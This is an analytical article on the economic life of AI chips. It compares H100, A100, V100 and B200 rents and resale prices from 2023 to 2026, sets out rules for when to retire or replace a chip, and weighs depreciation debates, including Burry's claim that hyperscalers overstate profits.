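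The buyer of a second-hand chip pays upfront for all its remaining years. A rational buyer will offer at most the expected rent minus running costs over those years, discounted to today, minus installation costs. Of the three prices, only the resale price depends on the chip's whole remaining economic life. It is also the hardest to interpret, since a low price can result from few remaining years, low expected rents or expensive installation.

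### The H100 since 2023

The longest public series comes from SemiAnalysis. The contract column in this table shows the middle half of rents for one-year contracts in its monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers. The composite combines the survey with prices collected online and gives hyperscalers the most weight, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. All prices are in dollars per GPU-hour.

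| Period | One-year contract | On-demand | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | – | – |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | – | 6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 3.90 | 4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.85–3.15 | 3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 2.50–3.00 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.82 |
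| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | Sold out | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | Sold out | – |

The often-quoted rise of almost 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, is the change in the midpoint of the contract range, which was $2.40 by April. The composite instead fell by four cents, probably because it relies heavily on posted prices.

Other indexes cover the rest of 2026. Silicon Data, which sells GPU price data, put the H100 at $2.10 on December 17, 2025, according to Princeton CITP. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of neocloud transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The latest figure, $2.95 for November 28, comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which doesn't name the index.

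Combining these figures into one series would be risky because advertised and paid prices differed by almost 30% in a single week. But data from one provider, the price-index company Ornn, show a similar rise. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used them to find that H100 rents rose 35% between January and October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A 35% rise from Silicon Data's December price would give $2.84. The rise also fits Zuckerberg's remark that the H100 had gained value over the year.

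iXBT.com's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), an article on a Russian-language technology site, reports a larger rise of 54% for the H100 from the same data. It seems to have confused two sets of numbers, because its highest and lowest figures, 143% and 9%, are the ones that Andreessen Horowitz gave for how far rents stood above a depreciation schedule. iXBT.com also describes a fall in the first quarter, when H100 rents dropped to about 23% below their January level. SemiAnalysis' contract rents rose in those same months. The short-term and contract markets may really have moved in opposite directions for a while, or one of the series may be misleading.

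### The A100

There is much less public price data for the A100. Silicon Data put its rental price at $1.35 an hour in December 2025, within Zeoli's range for six-year-old chips. Andreessen Horowitz found that it cost more to rent in October 2026 than in January. iXBT.com gives a figure of 9% for the A100, but if that measures how far the price was above a schedule of falling prices, the actual rise was smaller.

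In China's Yangtze River Delta, the 80-gigabyte A100 rented for an average of 6.77 yuan an hour in October (just under a dollar, at seven yuan to the dollar). The lowest asking rents had risen 8.6% in a day as customers took the cheapest stock, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000*. US export controls restrict China's supply of newer chips, so Chinese rents are a poor guide to A100 rents elsewhere.

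In December 2025, the A100 rented for more than its speed would suggest. The H100 can do about three times as many calculations per second but rented for only 1.6 times as much, so it offered more calculations per dollar. Customers who rented A100s presumably had jobs that couldn't use the extra speed, had software already set up for the older chip, or couldn't get anything better.

### CoreWeave's renewals

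The best-known evidence that customers will keep paying for older chips comes from CoreWeave. On its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), held on November 10, chief executive Michael Intrator told analysts that a customer had renewed the company's first contract for more than 10,000 H100s two quarters early, at a price within 5% of the original. The company also said it had signed several other deals for older GPUs that quarter.

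This renewal doesn't fit the market prices of the time. One-year rents were around $2.98 in the second half of 2023 and $1.75 in September 2025. If the customer originally paid the 2023 market rate, it renewed at about 60% above what others were paying. But CoreWeave didn't disclose the price, and the original may have been well below $2.98, since large, multi-year contracts are often cheaper per hour. The customer may also have paid extra to avoid moving its work. A cluster of 10,000 connected GPUs is harder to replace than a few servers, so this contract doesn't show what a typical H100 would have earned in late 2025.

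By the spring of 2026 the evidence was broader. SemiAnalysis reported that owners were renewing H100 contracts at the same rental rates as two or three years earlier, some of them through 2028, when a chip installed in 2023 would be five years old. SemiAnalysis helps customers find GPUs and sells price data, so it has a commercial interest in this market, but it doesn't depend on high H100 rents in the way CoreWeave does.

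In August 2026 CoreWeave's Intrator said that older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago, according to Fortune (2026). In November executives said they had raised prices across the company's products by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, a combined increase of 37.5%, according to IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter*.

CoreWeave has a strong financial interest in the claim that old chips keep earning money. It depreciates its equipment over six years and had about $46.9 billion of debt in November 2026. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that some of the company's bonds were yielding more than 16% and that its finance chief planned to issue new debt tied to customer contracts. Lenders will offer better terms if they believe that customers renew. Nvidia, which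 also benefits from that belief, owns close to 13% of the company. Still, a signed renewal is much better evidence than an executive's general remark about demand, because a customer has committed money to it.

Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on falling share prices, replied that CoreWeave's annualized revenue per megawatt of active power had fallen over the year to $9.2 million. He put its pre-tax return on invested capital at 2% to 3%. Revenue per megawatt can fall while rents rise if much of the capacity is still on contracts signed at older prices. The return on capital concerns whether the chips were a good investment. An owner can earn a poor return on a chip and still do better by running it than by switching it off.

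### Second-hand prices

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a computer, the DumpsterCluster, from 128 used V100s and ran language models on it for a year. They also traced the second-hand prices of two older chips.

| Chip | Price at launch | Price in March 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | $10,000 | $60 | 99.4% |
| A100, 40 GB | $12,000 | $1,900 | 84.2% |

The prices come from eBay listings, so they are asking prices and may be higher than what buyers pay. Most eBay sellers also offer small lots, while a hyperscaler that retired a data center would have tens of thousands of chips to sell and might have to accept a lower price. Cao and colleagues say that batch prices don't exist while the large clouds are still using a chip, so their data start three to four years after launch. The data therefore can't show what a three-year-old A100 would have sold for in bulk, the figure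 a lender or a company planning to sell would most like to know.

Cao and colleagues also fitted a curve to each chip's prices and concluded that GPUs lose value faster as they age. The A100 curve implies that the chip was still worth 73% of its launch price after four years and will be worth about 1.5%, or $180, after seven. The fit is almost perfect, probably because there are so few data points, so I would not put much weight on the forecast. But V100 prices did fall quickly. The team paid about $215 for each V100 in May 2024 and $170 in July, and less than two years later the same chip cost $60.

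Resale prices depend heavily on memory. The 80-gigabyte A100 sold for $5,800, three times as much as the 40-gigabyte version with the same processor, so a single price for "the A100" can be misleading. iXBT.com reports that 32-gigabyte V100s now sell for about $200 more than the smaller version, a difference several times the smaller version's whole price. Large language models need a lot of memory, so a chip with too little can lose most of its value while others of the same generation remain in demand.

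*The useful lives of machines*, a July 2026 newsletter from Blockworks, reports much higher resale values, with the H100 keeping nearly 80% of its original value and the A100 most of its value. But if Cao and colleagues' figure of $18,500 for a used H100 were 80% of the original price, a new one would have cost only about $23,000, which is less than most buyers paid. The shortage may have raised resale prices between March and July, and Blockworks may have meant the 80-gigabyte A100, which could explain some of the difference. Still, Blockworks takes its A100 claim from another report and gives no price, so the eBay figures are better evidence despite their weaknesses.

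### Cheap to buy but worth running

The A100's resale price is surprisingly low compared with its rent. An A100 rents for $1.35 an hour, according to Silicon Data, and costs $0.40 an hour to run, according to Zeoli, which leaves $0.95. At that rate, the 40-gigabyte version earns its eBay price of $1,900 in 2,000 hours, or 83 days of continuous rental. The 80-gigabyte version takes about eight months to earn its resale price.

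Buyers would bid up the price if they could really earn back their money in 83 days, but a GPU brings in no revenue until the buyer also has a server, a network connection, space, power, staff and a paying customer. The DumpsterCluster's 128 GPUs cost $7,680 at March 2026 prices, while the complete system cost about $22,000, even though every part was second-hand. A cloud company whose A100 is already in a rack has paid for everything around it. The chip may be worth $1,900 to an outside buyer and several times that to its present owner, in which case the resale price is a poor guide to how long the owner should keep it.

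The V100 sells for only $60 mainly because newer chips do far more work in the same space. In tests by Cao and colleagues, a single B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, processed as much text as 36 V100s when running a small language model, and as much as about 390 when running a larger one that no single V100 could hold. The V100s also used much more electricity per word. They make sense only where power is cheap and there is space to spare. Age and wear don't explain the low price, since only one of the 128 GPUs failed during the year, though Cao and colleagues had tested the chips first and rejected the weak ones.

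The low resale price does matter to lenders, and to any company whose depreciation schedule assumes a high resale value.

### Scarcity

Rents rose in 2026 mainly because customers couldn't get enough chips of any kind. SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage to AI agents that run many steps at once, to image and video generation, and to AI developers who renewed their leases on H100 clusters, which kept those chips off the market. The price of memory chips had also soared. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, so some operators delayed or canceled new data centers. An old chip becomes more valuable when its replacement is late or expensive, even if the old chip's condition hasn't changed.

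Higher rents lengthen a chip's economic life only if they last until the owner would otherwise have retired it. Suppose an owner expects to replace an H100 in 2028, when newer chips will be plentiful. A shortage in 2026 and 2027 might double what the chip earns in those years, but if the shortage ends by 2028, the owner will still replace the chip then. SemiAnalysis argues that higher rents extend the useful life of existing GPUs, which is true if the shortage continues, but we can't tell from 2026 rents whether it will.

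Resale prices don't separate the effect of a longer life from that of a shortage either. Take a chip that earns $5,000 a year after running costs and has three years left. At a discount rate of 15%, it is worth about $11,400. A fourth year of life would raise its value to $14,300. A one-year shortage that doubled the first year's earnings would instead raise it to $15,800, without extending the chip's life. So an old chip's value can rise from one year to the next even as its remaining life gets shorter.

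Comparing the rents of old and new chips removes part of the effect of scarcity, because a shortage raises both. Between January and October 2026, H100 rents rose 35% in Ornn's data while B200 rents rose 120%. The H100 lost 39% of its rental value relative to the B200, so it was becoming obsolete even as its rent rose. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, found the same pattern in Ornn's index over six weeks of spring 2026, when the B200's rent rose from $2.31 to $4.95 and its premium over the older H200 grew from $0.28 to $1.80.

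The H200 is an exception. Its rental price rose 160% by October, more than the B200's. It has the same processor as the H100 but much more memory, so memory may have been the scarcest component.

Prices on long contracts would best show what the market expects after the shortage. If customers thought H100s would be nearly worthless by 2029, they would pay much less per month on a five-year contract than on a one-year contract. In October 2026 a Chinese provider asked 84,000 yuan a month for each H100 server on a five-year contract, only 3.4% less than another quote for a one-year contract, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. A signed contract at that price would be strong evidence of a long life, but nobody had yet accepted the offer.

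### The same prices, read two ways

In December 2025, Kshirsagar argued in a piece for Princeton CITP that H100 rents had fallen 70% from their peak of over $8 an hour. He thought both the H100 and the A100 now earned little more than their operating costs. He also doubted that there were enough buyers for old chips, because most companies rent their computing power and the few that could run a used H100 were largely the ones trying to sell. He expected H100s in data centers short of power to become uneconomical at any rent once Blackwell chips were plentiful.

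So far this prediction has been wrong. Nvidia shipped large numbers of Blackwell chips in 2026, yet H100 rents rose. SemiAnalysis estimates that Blackwell now produces 30 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per second as Hopper did a year earlier. Part of that gain comes from better software, but even a much smaller advantage would have made H100 rents collapse if there had been enough new chips. Kshirsagar's claim about operating costs also conflicts with Zeoli's figures, in which an A100 rented at $1.35 brings in more than three times its cash cost.

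The 70% figure also depends on the starting point. The $8 peak was an on-demand price during the first shortage. One-year contract prices fell by 44% from the first half of 2023 to their low in October 2025, and by April 2026 they were only 21% below their level in the first half of 2023. Defenders who start in October 2025 or January 2026 have the opposite problem, because they measure from near the low.

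Critics had a better argument about the cost of buying the chips. Latent Space, a newsletter, estimated in 2024 that an H100 in a data center cost at least $50,000 to set up and maintain, before electricity and cooling. If rent had stayed at its October 2025 level of $1.70 an hour, an owner who rented the chip out every hour of the year would have needed 3.4 years to take in that much, and would have lost money if the chip lasted only three years. At $2.40 an hour, the owner would take in $50,000 in 2.4 years.

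*GPU Depreciation*, an anonymous wiki page, gives the critics' explanation of the rebound: late Blackwell deliveries, a boom in inference, and export controls that keep up demand for restricted chips. It argues that later generations may not benefit from similar conditions. Late deliveries look like a weaker explanation now than they did in the spring, because rents kept rising as deliveries improved. The boom in inference could last much longer.

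Defenders also err when they compare rents with depreciation. Andreessen Horowitz reported that rents for every GPU it tracked were 9% to 143% above a six-year straight line. But straight-line depreciation describes how a chip's book value declines, and its rent need not decline with it. If a chip rents for $2 an hour for exactly six years and then becomes worthless, six years is the right estimate of its life. Yet after three years its rent is 100% above the straight line, which has fallen to $1. Likewise, a rent below the line wouldn't show that six years is too long, because a chip can lose two-thirds of its rent in three years and still be worth running in the sixth.

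Other defenders rely on different evidence. Fortune (2025) reports that the research firm Alpine Macro considers the fears exaggerated, partly because new software also makes older chips such as the A100 faster. In MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve*, a neocloud executive says the company still uses GPUs it has fully depreciated, but does not say how many. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* argues that new designs, rather than failures, cause most of the loss in value, and that a fully depreciated A100 can still be the cheaper choice for large batch jobs. Ornn also advises data centers to buy financial protection against falling prices, which suggests that old chips do not reliably hold their value.

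## When an old chip stops being worth running

Whether an owner should keep running an old chip depends on the rent it earns and on what else the owner could do with its space and power. If both are plentiful, the slot would otherwise sit empty. The old chip has to earn much more to be worth keeping when power is scarce, because a newer chip could use that power instead.

### With power to spare

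An owner with spare power and space should keep running a chip as long as its hourly revenue exceeds its hourly cash cost for electricity, hosting and repairs. The purchase price doesn't matter, because the owner has already paid it and can't recover it by switching the chip off.

An owner who counted the purchase price would switch a chip off at a much higher rent. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market, costs about $0.78 an hour: $0.64 for depreciation over three years, $0.08 for electricity and $0.06 for maintenance. At a rent of $0.50 an hour, the owner would not cover the full cost but would still be $0.36 an hour better off than with the chip switched off.

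A cash cost of $0.14 is too low for most owners because it leaves out the server around the chip, the network, the space and the staff. Zeoli's figure of $0.40 for an A100 is a safer estimate. *Puro-2B* (2026), a paper on training a small language model cheaply, uses a reference rent of $1.79 an hour for an 80-gigabyte A100 in July 2026. At that rent, the owner covers the $0.40 cost if customers rent the chip about 22% of the time.

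An H100 costs more to run than an A100 because it uses more power. A reader's comment on Latent Space puts its consumption at nearly a kilowatt, which presumably includes a share of the server, since the chip itself draws at most 700 watts. Cooling and other overheads add 30% to 50%, according to Zhuang and colleagues, which brings the total to about 1.4 kilowatts. The same method gives about 0.8 kilowatts for an A100. If hosting costs rise in proportion to power, the H100's cash cost is about $0.70 an hour. It rented for close to $3 an hour in August 2026, according to Silicon Data figures reported by iXBT.com, so the H100 also covers its cash cost even if customers use it only a quarter of the time.

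An owner who keeps a chip also gives up its resale price. A used H100 sold for $18,500 in March 2026, and at these rates an owner would need about 11 months of continuous rental to earn that much. Keeping the chip is therefore better unless the owner expects rents to collapse or the chip to fail fairly soon.

Under this rule, rents would have to fall a long way before an H100 was worth switching off. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a paper on the cost of AI-generated content, estimates that the price of a given amount of new computing power falls by 30% a year. If the H100's rent fell from $3 at the same rate, it would take about four years to reach $0.70. An H100 installed in 2023 would have an economic life of about seven years, provided it physically lasted that long. If the rent halved every year, the chip would have only about two years left.

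### With power in short supply

If a site has no spare power, an old chip has to compete with the new chip that could use its electricity. The owner should replace it when

(rent − cash cost − purchase cost of the new chip) ÷ its kilowatts > (rent − cash cost of the old chip) ÷ its kilowatts

where all amounts are per hour. Only the new chip has a purchase cost, because the owner can still decide not to buy it. To get an hourly figure, the owner spreads the price over the new chip's expected life in equal payments with interest. Over five years at 10%, each year's payment is 26.4% of the price.

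The next table applies this rule to an A100 and an H100, with a B200 as the possible replacement. The B200 rented for $5.50 to $5.80 an hour in August 2026, according to iXBT.com, and the table uses the midpoint. For the B200's power use, the table uses the figure for the similar GB300, about 24,000 of which fit in a 50-megawatt cluster, according to SemiAnalysis. The cash cost is based on *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), which estimates that a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs costs $190,000 a year to run. New hardware costs about $34,000 per kilowatt, according to SemiAnalysis figures relayed in an online forum discussion, *4x one-time gain from Nvidia's margin gradually going down*. Cao and colleagues' price for a B200 server works out at a similar $36,000 per kilowatt. The calculation assumes that customers rent every chip around the clock.

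| | A100 (80 GB) | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour | $1.79 | $3.00 | $5.65 |
| Power, including cooling | 0.8 kW | 1.4 kW | 2.1 kW |
| Rent per kilowatt per hour | $2.24 | $2.14 | $2.69 |
| Cash cost per kilowatt per hour | $0.15 | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Purchase cost per kilowatt per hour | – | – | $1.02 |
| Margin per kilowatt per hour | $2.09 | $1.99 | $1.52 |

On these figures, even an owner short of power did better in August 2026 by keeping both old chips than by replacing them with B200s. The B200 earned more per kilowatt, but not by enough to cover its cost. The result for the H100 is fairly sensitive to the assumptions, which the next table changes one at a time. The table's lower hardware cost comes from the highest GPU cost, $2.27 billion, in a Morgan Stanley model of a 100-megawatt data center, as reported by the technology site Wccftech.

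| Assumption changed | Margin of H100 | Margin of B200 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.99 | $1.52 | Keep |
| Cash costs double | $1.84 | $1.37 | Keep |
| New hardware costs $22,700 per kilowatt | $1.99 | $1.86 | Keep |
| H100 needs only 1.0 kW | $2.85 | $1.52 | Keep |
| H100 rents for $1.70, B200 unchanged | $1.06 | $1.52 | Replace |
| Both rents double | $4.14 | $4.21 | Replace |
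| B200 earns 4.5 times as much as an H100 | $1.99 | $5.25 | Replace |

The price of electricity hardly matters at a site that uses all its power whichever chips it holds. Energy savings are also a weak reason to replace a chip at a site with power to spare. At the roughly $0.08 per kilowatt-hour implied by Carpinelli and colleagues' figures, an H100 uses about $980 of electricity a year. Halving that would save about $490 a year, while a new chip with the same computing power costs around $20,000. *CEO-DC* (2025), a study of data center upgrades, cites earlier advice to buy new GPUs every two years because their energy efficiency in inference doubles every three years. That may still make sense for reducing emissions.

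The decision depends mostly on how much more the new chip earns. With the first table's other inputs, a B200 has to earn 2.2 times as much as an H100 to justify replacing it. The market ratio in August was 1.9. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives the neocloud Nebius' on-demand prices from October 1 as $4.50 for an H100 and $8.50 for a B200, which is the same ratio. In tests by Cao and colleagues, the B200 processed 1.9 times as much text as the H100 with a 70-billion-parameter model and 2.1 times as much with an 8-billion-parameter one. The B200 ran newer software, so part of its lead may not come from the hardware. Kshirsagar, however, puts Blackwell's inference speed at four to five times the H100's. An owner whose own models gain that much is better off replacing its H100s at once if power is short, even if a cloud company that rents out identical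 chips at market prices is better off keeping them.

A general shortage of computing capacity raises rents, which gives an owner with spare electricity more reason to keep an old chip. If electricity is scarce, higher rents can instead give the owner more reason to replace it, because they increase the new chip's advantage in dollars while its purchase price stays the same. This holds only if the new chip is available at the usual price. In the spring of 2026 it often wasn't. SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

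Faster progress makes new chips more attractive, but it also makes them lose value sooner, so it doesn't always favor replacement either. The first table assumes that the B200's rent will stay constant for five years. If it falls by 30% a year instead, the owner has to recover more of the chip's cost early on, and the purchase cost in the first year rises from $1.02 to $1.73 per kilowatt per hour. That would cut the B200's margin to about $0.81, and the owner might do better to wait for a later generation.

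Brightman (2026), in *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?*, gives the example of a 50-megawatt data center that can't get more power. If new chips deliver twice as much computing per watt, replacing all the old ones doubles its output. The replacement would cost $34,000 per kilowatt, or about $1.7 billion. If the price of computing stays the same, the margin per kilowatt rises from $1.99 to $3.11, so replacing the chips pays. But Brightman points out that competitors will do the same. If the extra supply halves the price of computing, the margin is $0.92 with the old chips and $0.97 with the new ones, so the owner gains almost nothing by replacing them.

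### From training to inference

Owners can postpone retiring old chips by giving them different work. In theCUBE Research's value cascade, a chip moves from training to inference after about two years. One slow chip can hold up thousands of others in training, but an owner can divide the many separate requests in inference among small groups of chips. Léobet and colleagues describe a similar move to lighter work at the Jean Zay supercomputer.

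Old chips are better suited to the second phase of inference than to the first. In the first phase, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time and has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. Decoding speed therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. Bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed from one generation to the next, so a V100 has 27% of an H100's bandwidth but only 13% of its arithmetic speed.

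Experiments partly support using old chips this way. In *EcoServe* (2025), A100s consistently used less energy than H100s for decoding with a 27-billion-parameter model, because the H100s used little of their capacity. The better chip changed with the length of the text and the number of requests processed together. *GreenLLM* (2024) found that V100s and smaller T4s were often fast enough for small models, and used less energy than an A100 for models of up to a billion parameters. But for the 70-billion-parameter model that Cao and colleagues tested, the A100's electricity cost per token was almost twice the H100's. The results probably differ because the experiments used different models and numbers of requests per chip at once.

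The first limit on reuse is memory size. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. It fits on a single B200, which has 192 gigabytes, or on two 80-gigabyte A100s or H100s. It would need at least nine 16-gigabyte V100s, and more in practice because the chips also have to store data about each request.

Whether an old chip is worth running can depend on which model a customer uses. Cao and colleagues cite prices of $0.10 per million tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model and $0.88 for a 70-billion-parameter one. At the speeds they measured, each V100 could earn up to $0.63 an hour with the small model but only about $0.04 with the large one, which wouldn't cover the rent for the chip's space in most data centers.

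Old chips are also limited by their slower interconnect, the connections through which chips exchange data. V100s can exchange data with each other at 300 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for H100s and 1,800 for B200s. This matters when several chips share a model, because they commonly split each of its layers and exchange results repeatedly. Cao and colleagues avoided much of this traffic by giving each chip whole layers and passing only the finished results to the next chip. This worked, but they had to write their own software. An owner could also use new chips for prefill and old ones only for decoding. *GreenLLM* warns that the new chips would have to send the old ones a large amount of stored data about each prompt, which can take up much of the connection's capacity.

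New number formats also make old chips less competitive. Using fewer bits for each number lets a chip do more calculations per second and fit a larger model in its memory, usually with some loss of precision. *To Store or To Regenerate?* finds that the price of computing falls by 30% a year if one compares all chips at 16 bits, but by 41% if each chip uses the lowest precision its hardware supports. At those rates, the same computing would cost 12% and 4% of its original price, respectively, after six years. An old chip that doesn't support the new formats has to compete with the lower price, except for customers who need the extra precision.

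The cascade can also run in reverse. SemiAnalysis reports that many large inference jobs run best on the newest systems, such as the GB300 NVL72, which closely links 72 GPUs. These jobs often involve mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token but need enough memory for all of them. Some training jobs, by contrast, still get the best value from H100s. A chip's age therefore matters less than whether it suits the job, and an owner with many kinds of work is more likely to have a job that suits an older chip.

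### A long life and a fast loss of value

A chip can be worth running for six years and still lose most of its value in the first three. Economic depreciation, which is how much a chip's value to its owner falls over a year, depends on how fast its earnings decline as well as how long they last.

Suppose a chip's yearly earnings, after running costs, fall by 30% a year for six years, after which the owner retires it. For every $100 it earns in the first year, it earns $70 in the second, then $49, $34, $24 and $17. The total is $294, and $219 of that, or 74%, comes in the first three years. Straight-line depreciation charges 50% of the chip's cost in those three years. This calculation ignores interest.

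| End of year | Share of earnings still to come | Book value on a six-year straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 83% |
| 2 | 42% | 67% |
| 3 | 26% | 50% |
| 4 | 14% | 33% |
| 5 | 6% | 17% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

If the chip cost $30,000 and its value falls in line with its remaining earnings, it is worth about $7,700 after three years, while its book value is $15,000. The company correctly estimated how long the chip would last but underestimated how quickly it would lose value. Shortening the accounting life to three years would create a different error, because the chip's book value would reach zero with about a quarter of its earnings still to come.

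If a chip earns the same amount each year for six years, straight-line depreciation over that period is slightly too fast. Buyers pay less for earnings that are further away, so at an interest rate of 10% the chip still has 57% of its original value after three years, compared with 50% under straight-line depreciation.

The H100's history doesn't yet show which pattern is more realistic. Based on the midpoints of SemiAnalysis' one-year contract rents, its rent fell by an average of 21% a year from the first half of 2023 to October 2025, but by only 8% a year if the period is extended to April 2026. Over a six-year life with no running costs, a steady 21% decline would put 67% of the revenue in the first three years, and an 8% decline would put 56% there. Since both shares are above 50%, either would justify charging more of the cost early on. The 30% decline in the example is steeper than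 either, though rents could fall faster once new chips are plentiful.

### Bernstein, Brightman and a one-year payback

The brokerage Bernstein defended current accounting lives in November 2025, according to a summary on an Investing.com page titled *Bitcoin price today*. It argued that even five-year-old GPUs rent for far more than their cash operating costs, so their owners still earn solid margins, and it concluded that five to six years is a reasonable life. Its reasoning is essentially the rule for an owner with spare power. Bernstein made the argument when H100 contract rents were near their low, so it didn't depend on the rent increases of 2026. But a solid margin on an old chip isn't enough at a site short of power, where a new one might earn more.

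Bernstein also found that GPUs lose value fastest in their first year, partly because of early failures, and that resale prices then stabilize. The resale data from Cao and colleagues start too late to rule out a sharp early drop, but V100 and A100 prices fell faster over time, which casts doubt on the later stability.

Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, sets a stricter test. He asks whether an H100's revenue covers its running costs, its depreciation and an 8% annual return on its book value. He assumes that customers use the chip 60% of the time, and he depreciates it over five years. Fortune reports that, in his model, the H100 makes a profit of $36,000 in its second year and a loss of over $4,400 in its fourth. He concludes that its economic life is closer to three years than five.

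Even in Brightman's model, the owner should keep the chip running in year four. The profits and percentage returns that Fortune reports imply a purchase price of about $32,500, so the fourth year's costs include $6,500 of depreciation and about $1,000 for the return on capital. A loss of $4,400 therefore means the chip brought in about $3,100 more than it cost to run. Brightman says the chip still covers its marginal operating expenses. If he depreciated it over three years, as his conclusion suggests, it would have no book value left in year four, so both charges would disappear and the $4,400 loss would become a $3,100 profit.

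The size of the loss also depends on an unusually low rent. Brightman says H100 rents fell below $1 an hour in early 2026, but he explains in his endnotes that this was an open-market price, and that index prices and hyperscalers' on-demand prices had been $2 to $3 in December 2025. At 60% use, an extra $0.84 an hour would have eliminated the loss. Assuming he used a rent of $1, the chip would have broken even at about $1.84 and made about $2,700 at SemiAnalysis' March 2026 contract rent of $2.35. However, the model overstates profits in the early years. The second-year profit requires a rent of about $8.50 an hour even before running costs, more than the 2024 peak of nearly $8 that he cites.

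Brightman estimates that if AI hardware lasted two years, only $125 billion of the hyperscalers' projected $650 billion of capital spending in 2026 would add to their capital. Brightman seems to apply the two-year life to all of that spending, including land and buildings. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that the server rack makes up only two-thirds of the cost of a new AI data center, and most of the rest will outlast several generations of chips.

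Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, estimate how quickly a new AI data center pays for itself. They put the cost at $4.5 million for each rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, including its share of the land, building, power and cooling. Cloud companies' October 2025 list prices imply an annual rent of $6.6 million to $10.1 million per rack. After annual running costs of $190,000, a rack rented all the time would pay for itself in about five to eight months. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate about one year, because some capacity will be idle or faulty, large customers get discounts, and the owner has other overheads.

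One year is probably too short a payback estimate for most owners. The lowest of those list prices is $10.50 per GPU-hour, almost twice the B200's market rent of $5.65 in August 2026. At that rent, payback takes 16 months with constant use and 28 months with 60% use. Large customers usually sign four- or five-year contracts, on which SemiAnalysis says neoclouds earn annual returns of 10% to 20%. A five-year contract with level payments and a 15% return takes about 3.4 years to pay back. In China, Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports an H100 server on sale for 3.4 million yuan and a top rent of 85,000 yuan a month, so the buyer would need 40 months to recover the price even before running costs. This is a single quote, but it also suggests that payback times vary widely.

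A short payback time also doesn't show how long a chip will remain useful. A chip that pays for itself in one year could become worthless in the second or keep earning for ten. Carpinelli and colleagues argue that quick payback makes a short life less worrying for investors, but they still expect frequent replacement to reduce companies' leftover cash.

Bernstein and Brightman agree that old chips usually cover their running costs. They disagree mainly about whether a chip's economic life ends when it stops earning a return on its book value. That return matters for judging whether the chip was a good investment, but not for deciding whether to switch it off. They also disagree about rents, and the evidence so far favors Bernstein. In December 2023, SemiAnalysis put the full cost of an H100, including capital, at $1.525 an hour for a relatively poor operator borrowing at 13%. It also dismissed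 as nonsense CoreWeave's suggestion that such chips could last eight years. By August 2026, the H100 was renting for almost twice that hourly cost.

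## The claim that profits are overstated

In a post on X on November 10, 2025, Michael Burry, the investor famous for predicting the US housing crash, accused the hyperscalers of understating depreciation by assuming unrealistically long lives for their chips. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era."

### Burry's estimate

Li, in *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry accuses AI hyperscalers of artificially boosting earnings*, reports Burry's argument that buying far more Nvidia servers "on a 2-3 yr product cycle" should not have led companies to lengthen accounting lives, yet all the hyperscalers had done so. Burry estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 through 2028. Parker, in *The Useful Life Question*, lists the companies he meant as Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle.

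Burry's claim about "all" of the companies was already out of date, because Amazon had shortened the depreciation period for some of its servers ten months earlier. The claim was accurate for Oracle, which extended its period from five years to six in 2024, according to The Deep Dive's *Nvidia Answers Michael Burry's Claims With Detailed Accounting*.

Burry published higher figures in February 2026. The November percentages in this table come from Fortune (2025), and the February ones from Mishra's *Michael Burry Warns MSFT, GOOG, META Are Using 'Sinister' Accounting* (2026) and International Business Times UK's *Michael Burry Reveals 'Sinister' Accounting Tricks of Mag 7 Firms*.

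| Company | Profit overstated in 2028 (November estimate) | Profit overstated in 2026–2028 (February estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 26.9% | 48% to 62% |
| Meta | 20.8% | 30% |
| Amazon | – | 31% |
| Microsoft | – | 16%, or above 20% according to Mishra |
| Average | – | 24% |

Both articles on the February figures also say that if the companies depreciated chips over a realistic 2.5 years, their profits would vanish. That contradicts the percentages, because a company that overstates its profit by 24% still earns 81% of what it reports.

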